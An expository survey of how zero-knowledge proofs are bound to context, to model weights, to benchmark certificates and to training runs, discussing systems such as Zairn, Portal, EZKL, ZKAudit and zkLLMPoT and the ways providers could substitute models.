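Length labels keep the fields of one record apart. A system that uses the same hash function for several purposes also needs to keep those purposes apart. It usually does this through *domain separation*, which adds a label for the purpose to the data before hashing it.

Faz-Hernandez, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Hashing to Elliptic Curves*, explain why this matters. Many security proofs treat the hash as a random function that only one protocol uses. If two protocols hash the same value with the same function, the security proof for one or both may no longer apply. The remedy is to give each protocol its own tag:

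RO1(x) = RO("RO1" ‖ x) and RO2(x) = RO("RO2" ‖ x),

where RO is the shared hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The two protocols can then never hash the same string, so designers can treat RO1 and RO2 as separate random functions.

The tags must also be unambiguous. "RO1" and "RO2" work because they have the same length. If the tags were "RO1" and "RO12", the first protocol hashing "2x" and the second hashing "x" would both hash "RO12x". In general, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues require an encoding that never maps two different inputs to the same string. NIST builds purpose labels into its functions. In its example, a user adds the label "key fingerprint" when hashing a public key and later uses "email signature" when hashing an email.

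Zairn's formulas contain no purpose label, and the server uses the same H for the context digest and the nonce. This causes no confusion within Zairn because the two results have fixed, separate places in the public input.

### Cost and remaining assumptions

Adding the context made no measurable difference to Zairn's speed. Only three of the circuit's 474 constraints, or equations, concern the context. On a desktop computer, the median proving time over 50 runs was 76.12 milliseconds without the context and 76.00 milliseconds with it, a difference well within the normal variation between runs. An earlier prototype took 41 milliseconds, but Ootani attributes the slowdown to fixing an error in the distance calculation that had let people outside the radius pass.

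Binding takes this little computation partly because the circuit does not calculate hashes. The server calculates C and sends it to the phone, which copies it into the public input. The proof therefore fixes the number C, but only the server's calculation connects that number with a particular drop. If the server mistakenly issued the same C for the café and the bookshop, with the same epoch and nonce, a proof for the café would open both drops.

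Ootani classes this as an *operational assumption*, meaning that the system's operators must get it right because the cryptography does not enforce it. Ootani counts four to six such assumptions for the other designs that check context on the server or put only a nonce in the statement. Putting the full context in the statement leaves two, which are that the server issues correct values and keeps them fresh. The server no longer has to record which nonce belongs to which drop or make sure that every request gets a different nonce.

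The totals are only a rough guide, because for several designs Ootani's table marks more items as operational than the total includes. The assumption of correct issuance is also broad, since it includes matching every digest to the right drop. Removing the two nonce requirements is still a gain, because a mistake in either could let an old proof through.

Ootani also wrote server code for two designs. The version with a stored digest and separate nonces took 110 lines and had six ways to fail, while the version with full context and a shared nonce took 20 lines and had one. Opening ten drops took 1.88 seconds with the first and 0.86 seconds with the second. Most of this difference comes from the choice of nonce, since Ootani puts the two designs at 0.95 and 0.85 seconds when both use a shared nonce. The line counts come from one author's implementation of one application, so another programmer's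 might differ considerably.

### Fresh proving

Context binding stops an attacker from reusing an old proof, but it does not prevent *fresh proving*, which means generating a new one. In Zairn, the proving key and the drop's coordinates are public. Anyone can enter those coordinates as their own location, which gives a distance of zero, and produce a valid proof for the correct drop, epoch and nonce without being there.

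Ootani's definition of security excludes this attack. It is a game in which the attacker receives a valid proof for one drop and the server's records for two drops at the same point, and wins if the server accepts that exact proof for the other drop. Ootani proves that, if the server issues the right values, the attacker can win only by finding two inputs with the same hash. If the game allowed new proofs, the attacker could win against every design, because a valid witness is public.

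Knowledge soundness does not help here, because everybody knows some coordinates within the radius.

This limit removes much of the benefit in Ootani's example. A person who can enter the bookshop's coordinates into a proving program has no reason to look for an old café proof. Context binding is more useful if secure hardware in the phone attests to the location, because an attacker would then have to visit the place to make a new proof. Ootani points out that even with perfectly reliable location data, an honest visitor's proof for one drop would still work for another unless the statement included the drop. Binding also matters more when the witness is hard to obtain, which may be true of a provider's secret weights.

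### Portal

A public blockchain makes replay easier because everyone can see the proofs that users submit. *Portal* (Lauinger, Bezmez et al., 2024) presents a sign-on system in which a user proves a private fact, such as being over 18, to a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain). If the contract used a simple version of the check, anyone could copy the proof from the public logs and submit it as their own.

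Portal needs a nonce that the user cannot choose, but a public contract has no secret source of random numbers. It therefore uses the random values that Ethereum, the blockchain in question, generates as part of its normal operation:

1. The user asks the contract for a nonce. The contract takes the latest random value and stores it under the user's wallet address.
2. The user makes a proof with the nonce and the wallet address as public inputs.
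3. The user sends the proof in a signed transaction. The contract checks it against the stored nonce and the address of whoever signed the transaction, and then marks the nonce as used.

Someone who copies the proof has to sign a transaction with their own wallet. The contract then checks the proof against that wallet's address and rejects it, because the proof was made for a different address. The original user cannot reuse the proof either, because the contract has marked the nonce as used.

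Ootani places Portal at the level of a nonce in the statement, but this description omits the wallet address, which binds the proof to the person presenting it. Zairn's public input fixes the drop but includes no user, so it would not by itself stop one person from presenting another's proof for the same drop if both had the same nonce. The three levels are therefore not a complete ranking, because a system at a lower level may bind a fact that a system at a higher level omits.

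Portal's method also gives later auditors better evidence of when a proof was made than a verifier's word that the nonce was new. The blockchain records when the random value appeared and when the contract accepted the proof, so anyone can check that the user made the proof between those two times. Lauinger and colleagues rely on the blockchain to stay available and keep a consistent record.

The extra transaction to fetch the nonce cost $0.14 at November 2023 prices, and verifying the proof cost $1.76. The test circuit had about 9,290 constraints, and a laptop generated the proof in 195 milliseconds.

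Lauinger and colleagues limit their protection to claims about private data, since nobody can prevent the reuse of data that is already public. Portal also relies on the user to record private data truthfully unless another party vouches for it, so a user who records a false age can make a valid proof about it.

### Hermes' Seal

Portal and Zairn both let the verifier provide a nonce before the user makes a proof. A car broadcasting a hazard warning cannot wait for a nonce, because it does not know who is listening. *Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such broadcasts. In its main example, a car proves that it has recognised a stop sign and is keeping a safe distance from it, without revealing its speed or exact position. A car behind it that cannot see the sign can check the proof and slow down. Making the proof took 8 milliseconds with a graphics processor,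 and checking it took 1 millisecond.

The same car may make other kinds of proof, such as one that its object-recognition model reached a required score on a set of test images. If two kinds of proof had public inputs with the same layout, a receiver might accept one in place of the other. Hasan and colleagues prevent this with a four-byte domain label. The first byte identifies the application, the second shows whether the label is for a commitment or a signature, and the last two hold a version or counter. In hexadecimal, the commitment label is 00010000 for the stop-sign application and 01010000 for the model test.

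Much of the context is in a digital signature outside the proof. The car signs a message that includes:

- the domain label;
- hashes of the circuit, the verification key, the car's certificate and the proof;
- a commitment to the private data;
- the time and a nonce.

Unlike the token in Ootani's argument, the signature covers a hash of the proof, so it becomes invalid if someone attaches it to another proof. It shows that the signer vouched for the proof, but not that the signer computed it.

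The proof's statement includes some of the facts in the signed message. The circuit checks that a commitment has the correct label, then computes the commitment from the label, the private data, the time, the nonce and a secret random value. Changing the time or label would therefore affect both the proof and the signature. The hashes of the circuit and verification key appear only in the signed message, where the receiver can use them to identify which computation the proof is about.

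A receiver rejects a message if its time is too far from the present or if the receiver has already seen its nonce. This stops an outsider from recording a warning and broadcasting it again the next day. But the car chooses both the time and the nonce, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest car could sign messages with future times and send them later. Preventing this would require a challenge from the receiver or trusted hardware.

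The system also depends on a trusted authority, such as a road-safety regulator, to design the circuits and generate their keys. The proof starts from the results of the car's recognition model and shows only that they meet the safety rule, so the car could have made up favourable results without running the model on any camera images.

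## How is a proof tied to a particular model?

A car's proof in Hermes' Seal does not identify the recognition model whose results it uses. A proof of inference covers the model's own calculation, but it identifies a model only if someone has fixed the weights in advance and the verifier knows which ones.

### Private, fixed and hashed weights

EZKL is an open-source program that turns machine-learning models into circuits. Its users choose how each proof treats the weights, and EZKL's *Visibility*, a page of the documentation, explains the choices with a model that has a single weight c:

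f(x, y) = cx + y.

Let c = 3, x = 2 and y = 1, so the output z is 7. Suppose the prover publishes z but keeps x and y secret.

If c is *private*, the proof shows that the prover knows some x, y and c for which cx + y = 7. Any weight works, because the prover can set x = 0 and y = 7. Even if the inputs are public, say x = 2 and y = 1, a prover who would rather report z = 9 can use c = 4, for instance by editing the model file. The prover can choose a weight that produces whatever output they want, so the proof does not identify a model. By default, EZKL keeps the input and weights private and makes the output public, so developers have to change these settings if they want proofs about a particular model.

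If c is *fixed*, whoever sets up the circuit writes the number 3 into it. The equation becomes 3x + y = z, and the verification key works only for that equation. A prover with a different weight cannot make a proof that verifies under this key. The key therefore acts as a commitment to the weight, although the verifier never sees the weight itself. The proving key reveals the weight, so a provider with secret weights has to keep its proving key secret too.

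If c is *hashed*, it stays in the witness, and the circuit also computes h = H(c). The verifier receives z and h, and the prover proves that it knows x, y and c such that cx + y = z and H(c) = h. This alone does not restrict the choice of c, since the prover could use c = 4 and publish H(4) with a valid proof. To rule this out, the verifier must already know the right h and compare it with the one in the proof. Ootani's location app needed the same comparison for its context digest.

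This small example is insecure even with a fixed weight. As long as x and y are secret, the prover can choose them to produce any z, so the input needs a commitment as well.

The choice between fixed and hashed weights is mainly practical. With fixed weights, each new version of the model needs a new verifier. With hashed weights, the same verifier works for every version and only the expected hash changes, but proofs take longer to make.

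EZKL also warns of dictionary attacks, in which someone hashes likely values until one matches. Such an attack would quickly reveal c = 3. It could also show that a model a company claims as its own is an unmodified copy of an open one, unless the company mixes a random value into the hash.

*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) ties proofs to full-size image classifiers by hashing their weights. The provider commits to the architecture through the proof system's keys and to the weights through a hash, which the circuit computes with Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits. The main timings exclude the hash, as did all earlier work on neural networks, according to the paper. Without the hash, a proof with hidden weights shows only that some network with the right architecture classified the image. Including the hash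 added about as much computation as proving the classification itself.

The check is a basic requirement in later systems. For example, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* requires the weight matrix in every matrix multiplication to match a hash the provider has already committed to.

### Polynomial commitments

A *polynomial commitment* lets the prover avoid hashing every weight inside the circuit. It treats the weights as a polynomial, for instance by using them as coefficients. The weights 3, 1 and 4 become

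f(X) = 3 + X + 4X².

In the KZG scheme, which EZKL offers as another setting, the commitment is the number g raised to the power f(τ), where τ is a secret point. A setup procedure publishes g raised to the powers τ, τ² and so on, then deletes τ. Anyone with the weights can combine these published values into the commitment without knowing τ.

The proof system reduces its claims about the weights to the value of f at a random point r. Suppose r = 2. The prover reports f(2) = 3 + 2 + 16 = 21 and supports this with the factorisation

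f(X) − 21 = (X − 2)(4X + 9).

The factor X − 2 divides f(X) − v only if f(2) = v. The prover sends a commitment to the other factor, 4X + 9, and the verifier checks that the equation holds at τ. The verifier does this with a pairing, an operation that can check a product of two hidden exponents.

If the prover used other weights in the calculation, it would need the value of a different polynomial at r. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, and r comes from a range of about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so the substitution would almost certainly fail. The same holds for billions of weights, because even billions of points of agreement are a negligible share of that range.

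In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a multivariate version of KZG to make eight commitments for each block of a language model, one for each table of weights. The verifier receives the tables' values at random points and evidence that those values match the commitments, but never the tables themselves.

Anyone who kept a copy of τ could make false values pass. Solberg avoids this risk in Sable by building the polynomial commitment from an error-correcting code and hash trees, which need no secret setup.

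The verifier still has to compare the commitment with one it already knows, just as it would with a hash.

### What the commitment has to cover

A hash of the weights identifies only a list of numbers, and different models can share the same list. Suppose a model computes cx + y with c = 3. If a provider put the same c into a circuit for cx − y, the hash would match, but the output for x = 2 and y = 1 would be 5 instead of 7. The verifier therefore also needs to know the architecture and the circuit that represents it.

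The verification key normally ties a proof to a particular model, because each key works for only one circuit. But the verifier has to get the key from a source it trusts. A provider who could send its own key with each proof could choose a circuit that computes something else or leaves out some of the equations.

A model's output also depends on its *numerical format*. Provable models usually store weights as integers with a separate scale. The integer 96 represents 3 if the scale is 1/32, but 0.75 if the scale is 1/128. Sable therefore identifies each model by both the commitment to the weights and a hash of every other constant, including the scales, the rounding steps and the tables for functions such as the exponential.

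Solberg has a registry publish both values and requires that the server never supply either. For an open model, anyone can recompute them from the original weights and the published conversion program, so nobody has to trust the registry. Sable's security also assumes every committed weight is between −127 and 127. Recomputing the commitment confirms this for an open model, but a provider with secret weights would need to prove it once per release.

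These values identify the integer version of a model, but a customer who sees "Qwen3-32B" advertised probably expects the version its developers released. The two versions can perform similarly. Solberg found that the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems.

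For a commercial service, Song argues for a much broader identity. A provider could keep the right weights but change the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, or reduce the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. Song's identifier, called *model_id*, therefore commits to:

- the weights in the format the service actually uses;
- the sequence of operations;
- the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens;
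- the hidden prompts and the templates that format requests;
- the rules for choosing tokens and for stopping.

Everything except the weights is small, so each proof can open it in full without showing it to the customer. Solberg's simpler approach to hidden prompts requires the customer to receive the whole token sequence, including any instructions the server added, and to reject a proof about a sequence with a hidden beginning. This suits open models better than models from companies that treat their prompts as trade secrets.

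One product may also need several identities. For example, if a second model writes the reasoning summary shown to customers, Song would give that model a separate *model_id*.

An identifier can also cover less than its name suggests. The proof by Liang and colleagues covers most of the arithmetic in a specially designed type of language model. The model also needs correction values, which a smaller network normally calculates, but the proof takes these as given. Their experiment with trained models used correction values from the original networks without proving them correct. A matching identifier therefore provides no evidence about that part of the calculation.

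### From a product name to a hash

A person or institution has to establish that a commitment belongs to the product a clinic bought, because no circuit can do this. Liang and colleagues assign this task to a trusted registrar, who checks the model's declared structure and the size of its numbers, fixes the commitments and publishes an identifier before any requests arrive. They state that their protocol does not itself guarantee correct registration.

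Aryaethn (2025), in *ERC-7992*, proposes a public registry for smart contracts on Ethereum. The proposal is a draft standard, and its model record has five fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| modelHash | Hash of the weights and architecture |
| circuitHash | Hash of the circuit |
| vkHash | Hash of the verification key |
| proofSystemId | Short code for the proof system and its version |
| uri | Optional link to further information |

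The registry gives each record a number, the *modelId*. To check a proof, a contract passes this number to a verifier contract, which must look up the current record and reject any proof that does not match it. The draft defines an error, ModelMismatch, for a valid proof that belongs to a different model.

The record has no separate field for a tokenizer or hidden prompt, so the publisher would have to include these in one of the hashes. The draft also doesn't require the registry to check that the hashes match the model described at the link. A clinic that relies on the record therefore has to know who owns it and trust that the owner registered the right model.

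The owner can also change the record later. The draft lets each registry decide whether a new version of a model keeps its old number or gets a new one, as long as the registry documents its policy. Suppose a clinic's contract stores only the number 17, and the owner replaces the hashes in record 17 with those of a smaller model. Proofs about the smaller model will now pass, and a proof about the original model that passed before the change would fail if anyone checked it again.

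Aryaethn calls this problem "Model Commitment Drift" and advises users to *pin* the model, which means storing the expected hashes together with the number. The draft's alternative is to check whether the owner has marked the record as deprecated. This protects less well because an owner can update a record without deprecating it. With pinning, however, the clinic has to approve every legitimate update before its contract will accept the new model.

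When a model's record is updated, the registry publishes the old and new hashes. But the announcement of a successful check includes the model's number but not its hashes, so an auditor who wants to know which weights produced an old result has to work out which version of the record was current at the time.

The draft's sample code shows how easily a programmer could forget to check which model a proof is about. It gives the proof-checking function the hash of the verification key, the input commitment and the output, but not modelHash. That function is a placeholder that accepts everything. A real function with the same inputs could work for fixed weights, because the key would identify them. If the weights are hashed instead, two models with the same architecture can share a key, so the function could accept a proof about either one. The draft's text requires verifiers to reject mismatched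 commitments, so a verifier with this gap would not comply.

### Benchmark certificates and live services

A clinic ultimately wants to know whether the model reads scans well, and a hash can connect the model to test results. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, developed an early version of this idea with EZKL. It lets a provider with secret weights W publish a test score that others can check:

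1. The provider runs the model on a public test set and makes a proof for each answer. Every proof contains the hash H(W).
2. The provider publishes the proofs as a certificate. It can instead publish a single proof that all the others are valid, that H(W) is the same throughout and that the score is correct.
3. Later, a customer sends a new input x* and receives an answer with a proof, which also contains a hash of the weights.
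4. The customer checks the proof and compares its hash with the one in the certificate.

H(W) must stay the same throughout the test. Otherwise, a provider could train many models and answer each question with one that happened to get it right.

The first two steps show only that a model with the stated score exists, not that the provider serves it to customers. South and colleagues note that anyone can safely copy a certificate repeatedly, and they recommend posting it in several places. Copying is harmless if people read the certificate as a claim about the weights behind H(W), but the certificate is misleading when a provider presents it as evidence about a service that runs other weights.

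South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. In their example, a vendor adjusts a model to make it safer and less biased, which makes it slightly worse at its main task. The vendor publishes the safety results and then serves the unadjusted model. Users can't detect the switch from the certificate, which is genuine, but they can detect it from a proof produced by the live service, because the unadjusted model has a different hash.

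Proofs were too slow to make for every answer, so South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer at once and prove the answer later if a customer challenges it. They acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee. The later proof shows that the provider has the certified model and that the model gives the same answer, but not that the model produced the original answer.

A cheaper substitute therefore goes unnoticed whenever its output matches the certified model's. If the two disagree on 5 percent of scans, there is about a 21 percent chance (0.95³⁰) that thirty random challenges would all miss the switch. Kang and colleagues, who had earlier proposed a similar system of challenges, calculated that a customer needs 72 random checks to be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of predictions were altered.

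South and colleagues experimented with models of at most about a million weights, including a tiny language model. Those sizes are now out of date, since FlashProve has handled a far larger model. The two hashes still need to be compared, whatever the model's size.

### Checking every part of the model

Some proof systems divide a large model into parts and prove each one separately. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) does this for the layers of a language model, which lets many computers work on the proof at once. Dividing the proof also gives a provider another way to substitute weights, because it might prove some layers with the advertised model's weights and others with those of a model that costs less to run.

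Wang prevents this with a single commitment, c_W, the top value of a hash tree over the weights of all the layers. Every layer's proof has c_W as a public input, and its circuit checks that the layer's weights belong to that tree. The verifier then:

- compares c_W with the value announced for the model;
- checks the proof for every layer;
- checks that the output of each layer is the input of the next.

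The guarantee covers only the layers that the verifier checks. Wang also describes an audit that needs less computation because it checks only the layers where small changes affect the output most. For the language model GPT-2, checking the most sensitive half of the layers covers about 65 percent of the model's total sensitivity, compared with 54 percent for a random half. A matching c_W would then identify only part of the model, because a provider could still substitute weights in the unchecked layers, particularly if it knew in advance which layers the auditor would choose.

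The comparison also depends on how the provider announces c_W. If the provider gave one value to an auditor and another to a clinic, both could find a match even though they were dealing with different models. A public registry makes this harder, as does comparing c_W directly with the hash in a benchmark certificate.

Wang's security proof also assumes that each circuit represents its layer correctly. Comparing commitments would not reveal an error in a circuit, because every honest proof would have the same error.

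### Sameness and quality

When the hashes match, the clinic knows it is using the model that was tested, but not that the model is good. South and colleagues note that a provider could train a model specifically to score well on the chosen tests and then serve that same model. It would pass every check and still be "fundamentally bad". Liang and colleagues likewise say that their protocol does not guarantee the model's quality.

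A certificate can also hide problems that the test results would reveal. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system with good overall accuracy that works much better for white and male faces than for others. An auditor can discover the difference if the provider publishes every answer, but not if it publishes only a proof of the average score, which better protects the model from imitators.

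A hash mismatch also doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than the certified one. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated hash, so the hash can't distinguish a corrected model from a cheaper replacement. After every update, however small, the provider has to repeat the evaluation or its customers have to accept a certificate for an older version.

A match also does not reveal what the provider did to produce a particular answer. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, July 2026) showed that a valid proof does not establish how much computation the provider carried out. A commitment identifies the weights but does not record where they came from, so a customer who cares about the training data or method needs a proof of training.

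## Does a proof of training carry over to the deployed model?

A proof of training can show which data and procedure produced a set of weights, but not which weights a provider is running. To show that the provider is running the trained weights, every proof of inference the service produces must use the same model commitment as the training proof.

### What a proof of training certifies

In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gave the idea a formal definition. Their examples include a lender accused of neglecting fairness safeguards and a company accused of stealing another company's model. Either might want to show how it trained its model without revealing the model or the data. The prover publishes a commitment C_D to the training data and a commitment C to the weights. The statement is roughly:

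There exist D, W and r such that Open(C_D, D) = 1, Open(C, W) = 1 and Train(D, r) = W.

Here D is the data and W is the weights. Train is the stated procedure, including the architecture, the learning rate and the number of steps. r is any randomness the procedure uses, such as the order of the examples.

A model with a single weight shows what the proof has to check. Suppose the model predicts y = wx, and training adjusts w after each example to reduce the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule is

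w′ = w − 0.1 · x(wx − y).

Training starts with w = 1 and uses the example x = 2, y = 6, then x = 1, y = 5. The first step changes w to 1.8, and the second changes it to 2.12. The proof must show that both steps follow the rule, that the second starts from 1.8, and that C contains 2.12. It must also fix the order of the examples, because the reverse order gives 2.04.

Each step of training a neural network needs a forward pass to make a prediction, a backward pass to work out how each of its millions or billions of weights contributed to the error, and an update to those weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness.

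The first systems therefore handled simple models. Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, on 262,144 records. Training took about a second and the proof about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory phase that they did not time. More recently, *ZKBoost* (2026) presented a proof of training for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

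A provider can properly show every clinic the same proof of training for years, because the training run is over and will not change. But the provider could attach that proof to a different model. Suppose it trains a model on scans from patients who consented, and publishes a proof that ends in the commitment C₁. It then trains a more accurate model, with commitment C₂, on scans it had no permission to use. If it serves the second model but shows clinics the first model's proof, the proof will still verify. As with a benchmark certificate, a clinic can discover the switch only by comparing C₁ with the commitment in the live service's proofs.

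### The link from training to inference

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built this comparison into a system called ZKAudit, which has separate training and audit stages. The training stage works as follows:

1. The trainer commits to every training example and publishes the sorted list of commitments.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the examples. Otherwise, a trainer could pick an order that secretly changes the model's behaviour on particular inputs.
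3. The trainer proves each training step, starting from random weights or a public pre-trained model.
4. The trainer publishes these proofs and a commitment C to the final weights.

In the audit stage, a user asks for the value of some function of the data and the weights, and the trainer returns the result with a proof. If the function runs the model on one input, the proof is a proof of inference. The audit circuit hashes the weights again, so the verifier can compare the hash with C.

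The clinic needs three checks to cover the whole chain. First, it verifies the training proof, whose public input contains C_D and C. Second, it confirms that C is the commitment registered for the product it bought. Third, for each scan, it verifies a proof of inference and checks that the same C appears there. If either comparison of C fails, the proofs are still valid, but they are about different weights.

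The comparison can also fail when the weights are the same. ZKAudit mixes a random value into the hash of the weights, and a new random value would give a different hash. The provider must therefore reuse the old value or prove that the two commitments contain the same weights. The same problem arises if the training proof uses a hash and the inference proof uses a polynomial commitment.

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe a pipeline from raw data through training to inference, in which each stage needs a proof that its input is the previous stage's output. They argue that researchers should design the proofs for different stages to link efficiently. In early 2025 they knew of no system that covered the whole pipeline.

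A complete chain does not identify who trained the model. Someone who stole the weights and the random value could show clinics the original trainer's certificate and make inference proofs that match C. The thief could not make a new proof of training without the data, but would not need one. To use a proof of training as a defense against an accusation of theft, as Garg and colleagues suggest, a company would therefore also have to tie its identity to the proof.

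Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on recommender systems and on MobileNet v2, a small image classifier. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Each proof was about 9 kilobytes and took 10 milliseconds to check. Provable training reduced accuracy only slightly. On a set of flower photographs, for example, the model classified 79.7 percent correctly, compared with 80.4 percent after ordinary training.

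### Receipts for individual answers

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) extends the chain to individual predictions with a system called Arc. It is meant for groups, such as banks, that want to train a model together without showing each other their customers' records. They can do this through secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate with data split between them so that none sees the whole. Arc also allows ordinary training or inference on unprotected data, but then requires a proof of training or inference.

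After training, the model's owner receives a *receipt* containing commitments to every dataset, the randomness used in training and the finished model, along with signatures from the data owners. A client who later requests a prediction specifies the commitment of the model it wants. The computers that run the model stop if the model commitment in the owner's receipt is different, or if the weights the owner supplies do not match the commitment.

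They then add commitments to the client's input and to the answer, and the model's owner signs the extended receipt. This gives the client a short record linking the answer to the training data. Months later, the client can use it to request an audit, for instance to find which bank's data most influenced a decision. The owners supply the data and model again, and the auditing computers check everything against the receipt. If something does not match, the computers can identify who supplied the wrong material. Clients cannot request audits of predictions they never received.

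Checking a large dataset against a hash is slow in multi-party computation. Lycklama and colleagues instead use a polynomial commitment, which requires comparing values at only one random point. They report that this is up to 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches, with commitments up to a million times smaller.

The experiments on training and auditing used multi-party computation, so these results do not show that the version with full zero-knowledge proofs is practical. In that setting, a joint signature can replace the proof of training if at least one of the computers that produced the signature was honest. ZKAudit does not need this assumption.

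### zkLLMPoT

Proving every training step of a large language model is still very expensive. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid most of the cost by proving a different statement. The full title calls the system a "zero knowledge proof of training", but it certifies how well the finished model performs on texts that an auditor chooses. The statement is

v = L(f(S)),

where f is the model with the committed weights, S is the auditor's texts and L is a measure such as the *loss*, which is lower when the model predicts each next token better. The protocol has a strict order:

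1. The auditor chooses L and a range of acceptable results, and the trainer fixes the circuit.
2. The trainer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses S and sends it to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on S and proves the result v.
5. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and v is in the range.

The trainer has to fix the weights before seeing the texts, so it cannot prepare the model for the test. This makes the certificate stronger than one for a public test set, which a provider could train for. A clinic that receives the certificate later can verify only the proof, so it has to rely on the auditor or a public record for evidence that the trainer committed to the weights before seeing the texts. The auditor also needs new texts for the next version of the model, since the trainer has now seen the old ones.

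The auditor can also compare the loss on two sets of texts, which can reveal unequal treatment of two groups. A very low loss on a particular text suggests that the model memorised it during training, although this is only statistical evidence.

The statement leaves out the training data, the training procedure and the number of steps, so a company could copy another company's weights and obtain the same certificate as the company that trained them. zkLLMPoT is therefore not a proof of training by Garg and colleagues' definition, and Liang, Guo and colleagues draw this contrast themselves. It is closer to a benchmark certificate with a better testing procedure.

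A zkLLMPoT proof binds the auditor's result to particular weights. If the service's inference proofs contain the same commitment, a clinic knows that the service runs the model the auditor tested. However, zkLLMPoT commits to an integer copy of the weights, so the result applies to the service only if the service runs that copy or the provider proves how the weights it runs are related to that copy.

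Liang, Guo and colleagues report running times and proof sizes for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. Proving took from 41.0 seconds for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B to 58.8 seconds for OPT-1.3B. Verification took less than half a second, and the proofs were about 17 to 20 MiB. The trainer also needed 138 to 206 seconds to commit to the weights, but can reuse that commitment in later audits. For a model with 13 billion weights, the estimated proving time was 131 seconds.

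These times are for 512 tokens, which is less than a page of text, so a broad evaluation would take much longer. They are also not timings of complete proofs about trained models. Each is a sum of separate measurements for each type of operation, using made-up numbers in tables of the right size. The prover had an Nvidia A100 graphics processor to itself. When other users shared the machine, some runs were up to 70 times slower.

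The paper compares zkLLMPoT with four earlier systems, including Kaizen and Confidential-DPproof, both from 2024. Kaizen proves training steps for deep neural networks, and Confidential-DPproof shows that training followed a method designed to protect the privacy of the people in the data.

| System | Model | Weights | What the prover proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | A training run | 10 minutes, plus an hour of data checks |
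| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | One training step | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | One training step on one image | 328 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | A training run with a privacy guarantee | 100 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One evaluation on 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds |

zkLLMPoT handles a model at least a hundred times larger than the others in less time, mainly because it has no backward pass, no updates and no repetition. The table is thus a history of what researchers could prove about trained models, and it does not show that proving a training run has become cheap. The paper's version also contains two slips. It lists the hour that Garg and colleagues spent checking data as time to commit to the weights, and it gives ZKAudit's classifier the verification time of the recommender system.

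### When the weights change after training

Providers often alter a model between training and release. In the example with one weight, a provider might round 2.12 to 2.1 to save memory. This changes the hash completely, and the prediction for x = 10 changes from 21.2 to 21. The proof of training is still valid, but only for the weight 2.12, which the provider no longer uses.

Rounding weights in this way is called *quantisation*. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) treats the original model and the quantised model as separate relations with separate outputs, so a proof about one does not cover the other. The problem can arise even if both training and inference are provable. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that training needs more precise arithmetic than inference, because each update is a small fraction of the weight it changes. A provider that trains with fine-grained integers and serves the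 model with coarser ones also has to prove the conversion, though the conversion is a much smaller calculation than training.

*Fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on new data, changes the weights more substantially. Many developers use a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + BA.

A and B are narrow matrices, so specifying their product takes few new numbers. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while a correction with eight rows in A and eight columns in B has only 65,536. The pair is called an *adapter*, and a provider can swap adapters without changing W₀. A verifier who compares only the commitment to W₀ would then find a match even though the model behaves differently, so the commitment has to cover the adapter as well.

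*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also known as VeriLoRA, is a proof system for this kind of fine-tuning. It proves the forward pass, backward pass and update of every step while keeping the weights and data secret. It outputs the final adapter with proofs of all the steps that produced it. To extend the chain, the clinic would check that fine-tuning began from the W₀ in the original training proof and that the service's inference proofs use the same W₀ and the resulting adapter.

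Proving one training step on one example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the intermediate values took another 156 and 554 seconds, respectively. At those rates, a thousand steps with the smaller model would take a little over three days, and fine-tuning normally uses several examples per step. Verification took less than four seconds per step.

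*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines the proofs of all the training steps into one proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes. The statement being proved includes a public starting model, the declared training program and a list of data sources with their licences. The paper reports that proving takes 17 to 31 seconds per step.

A provider could also try to prove less than the full training run. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a description of a dataset, signed by an authority, to the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights, and then to a particular question and answer. But a correctly calculated difference does not by itself show that training on that dataset caused it, so this evidence is weaker than a proof of every training step.

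If the auditor is allowed to see the weights and data, it can repeat part of the training instead. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the provider seals a record of every fine-tuning step, and the auditor then reruns randomly chosen steps from saved checkpoints. But if 5 of 200 steps are wrong, a random selection of 10 includes at least one of them only 23 percent of the time.

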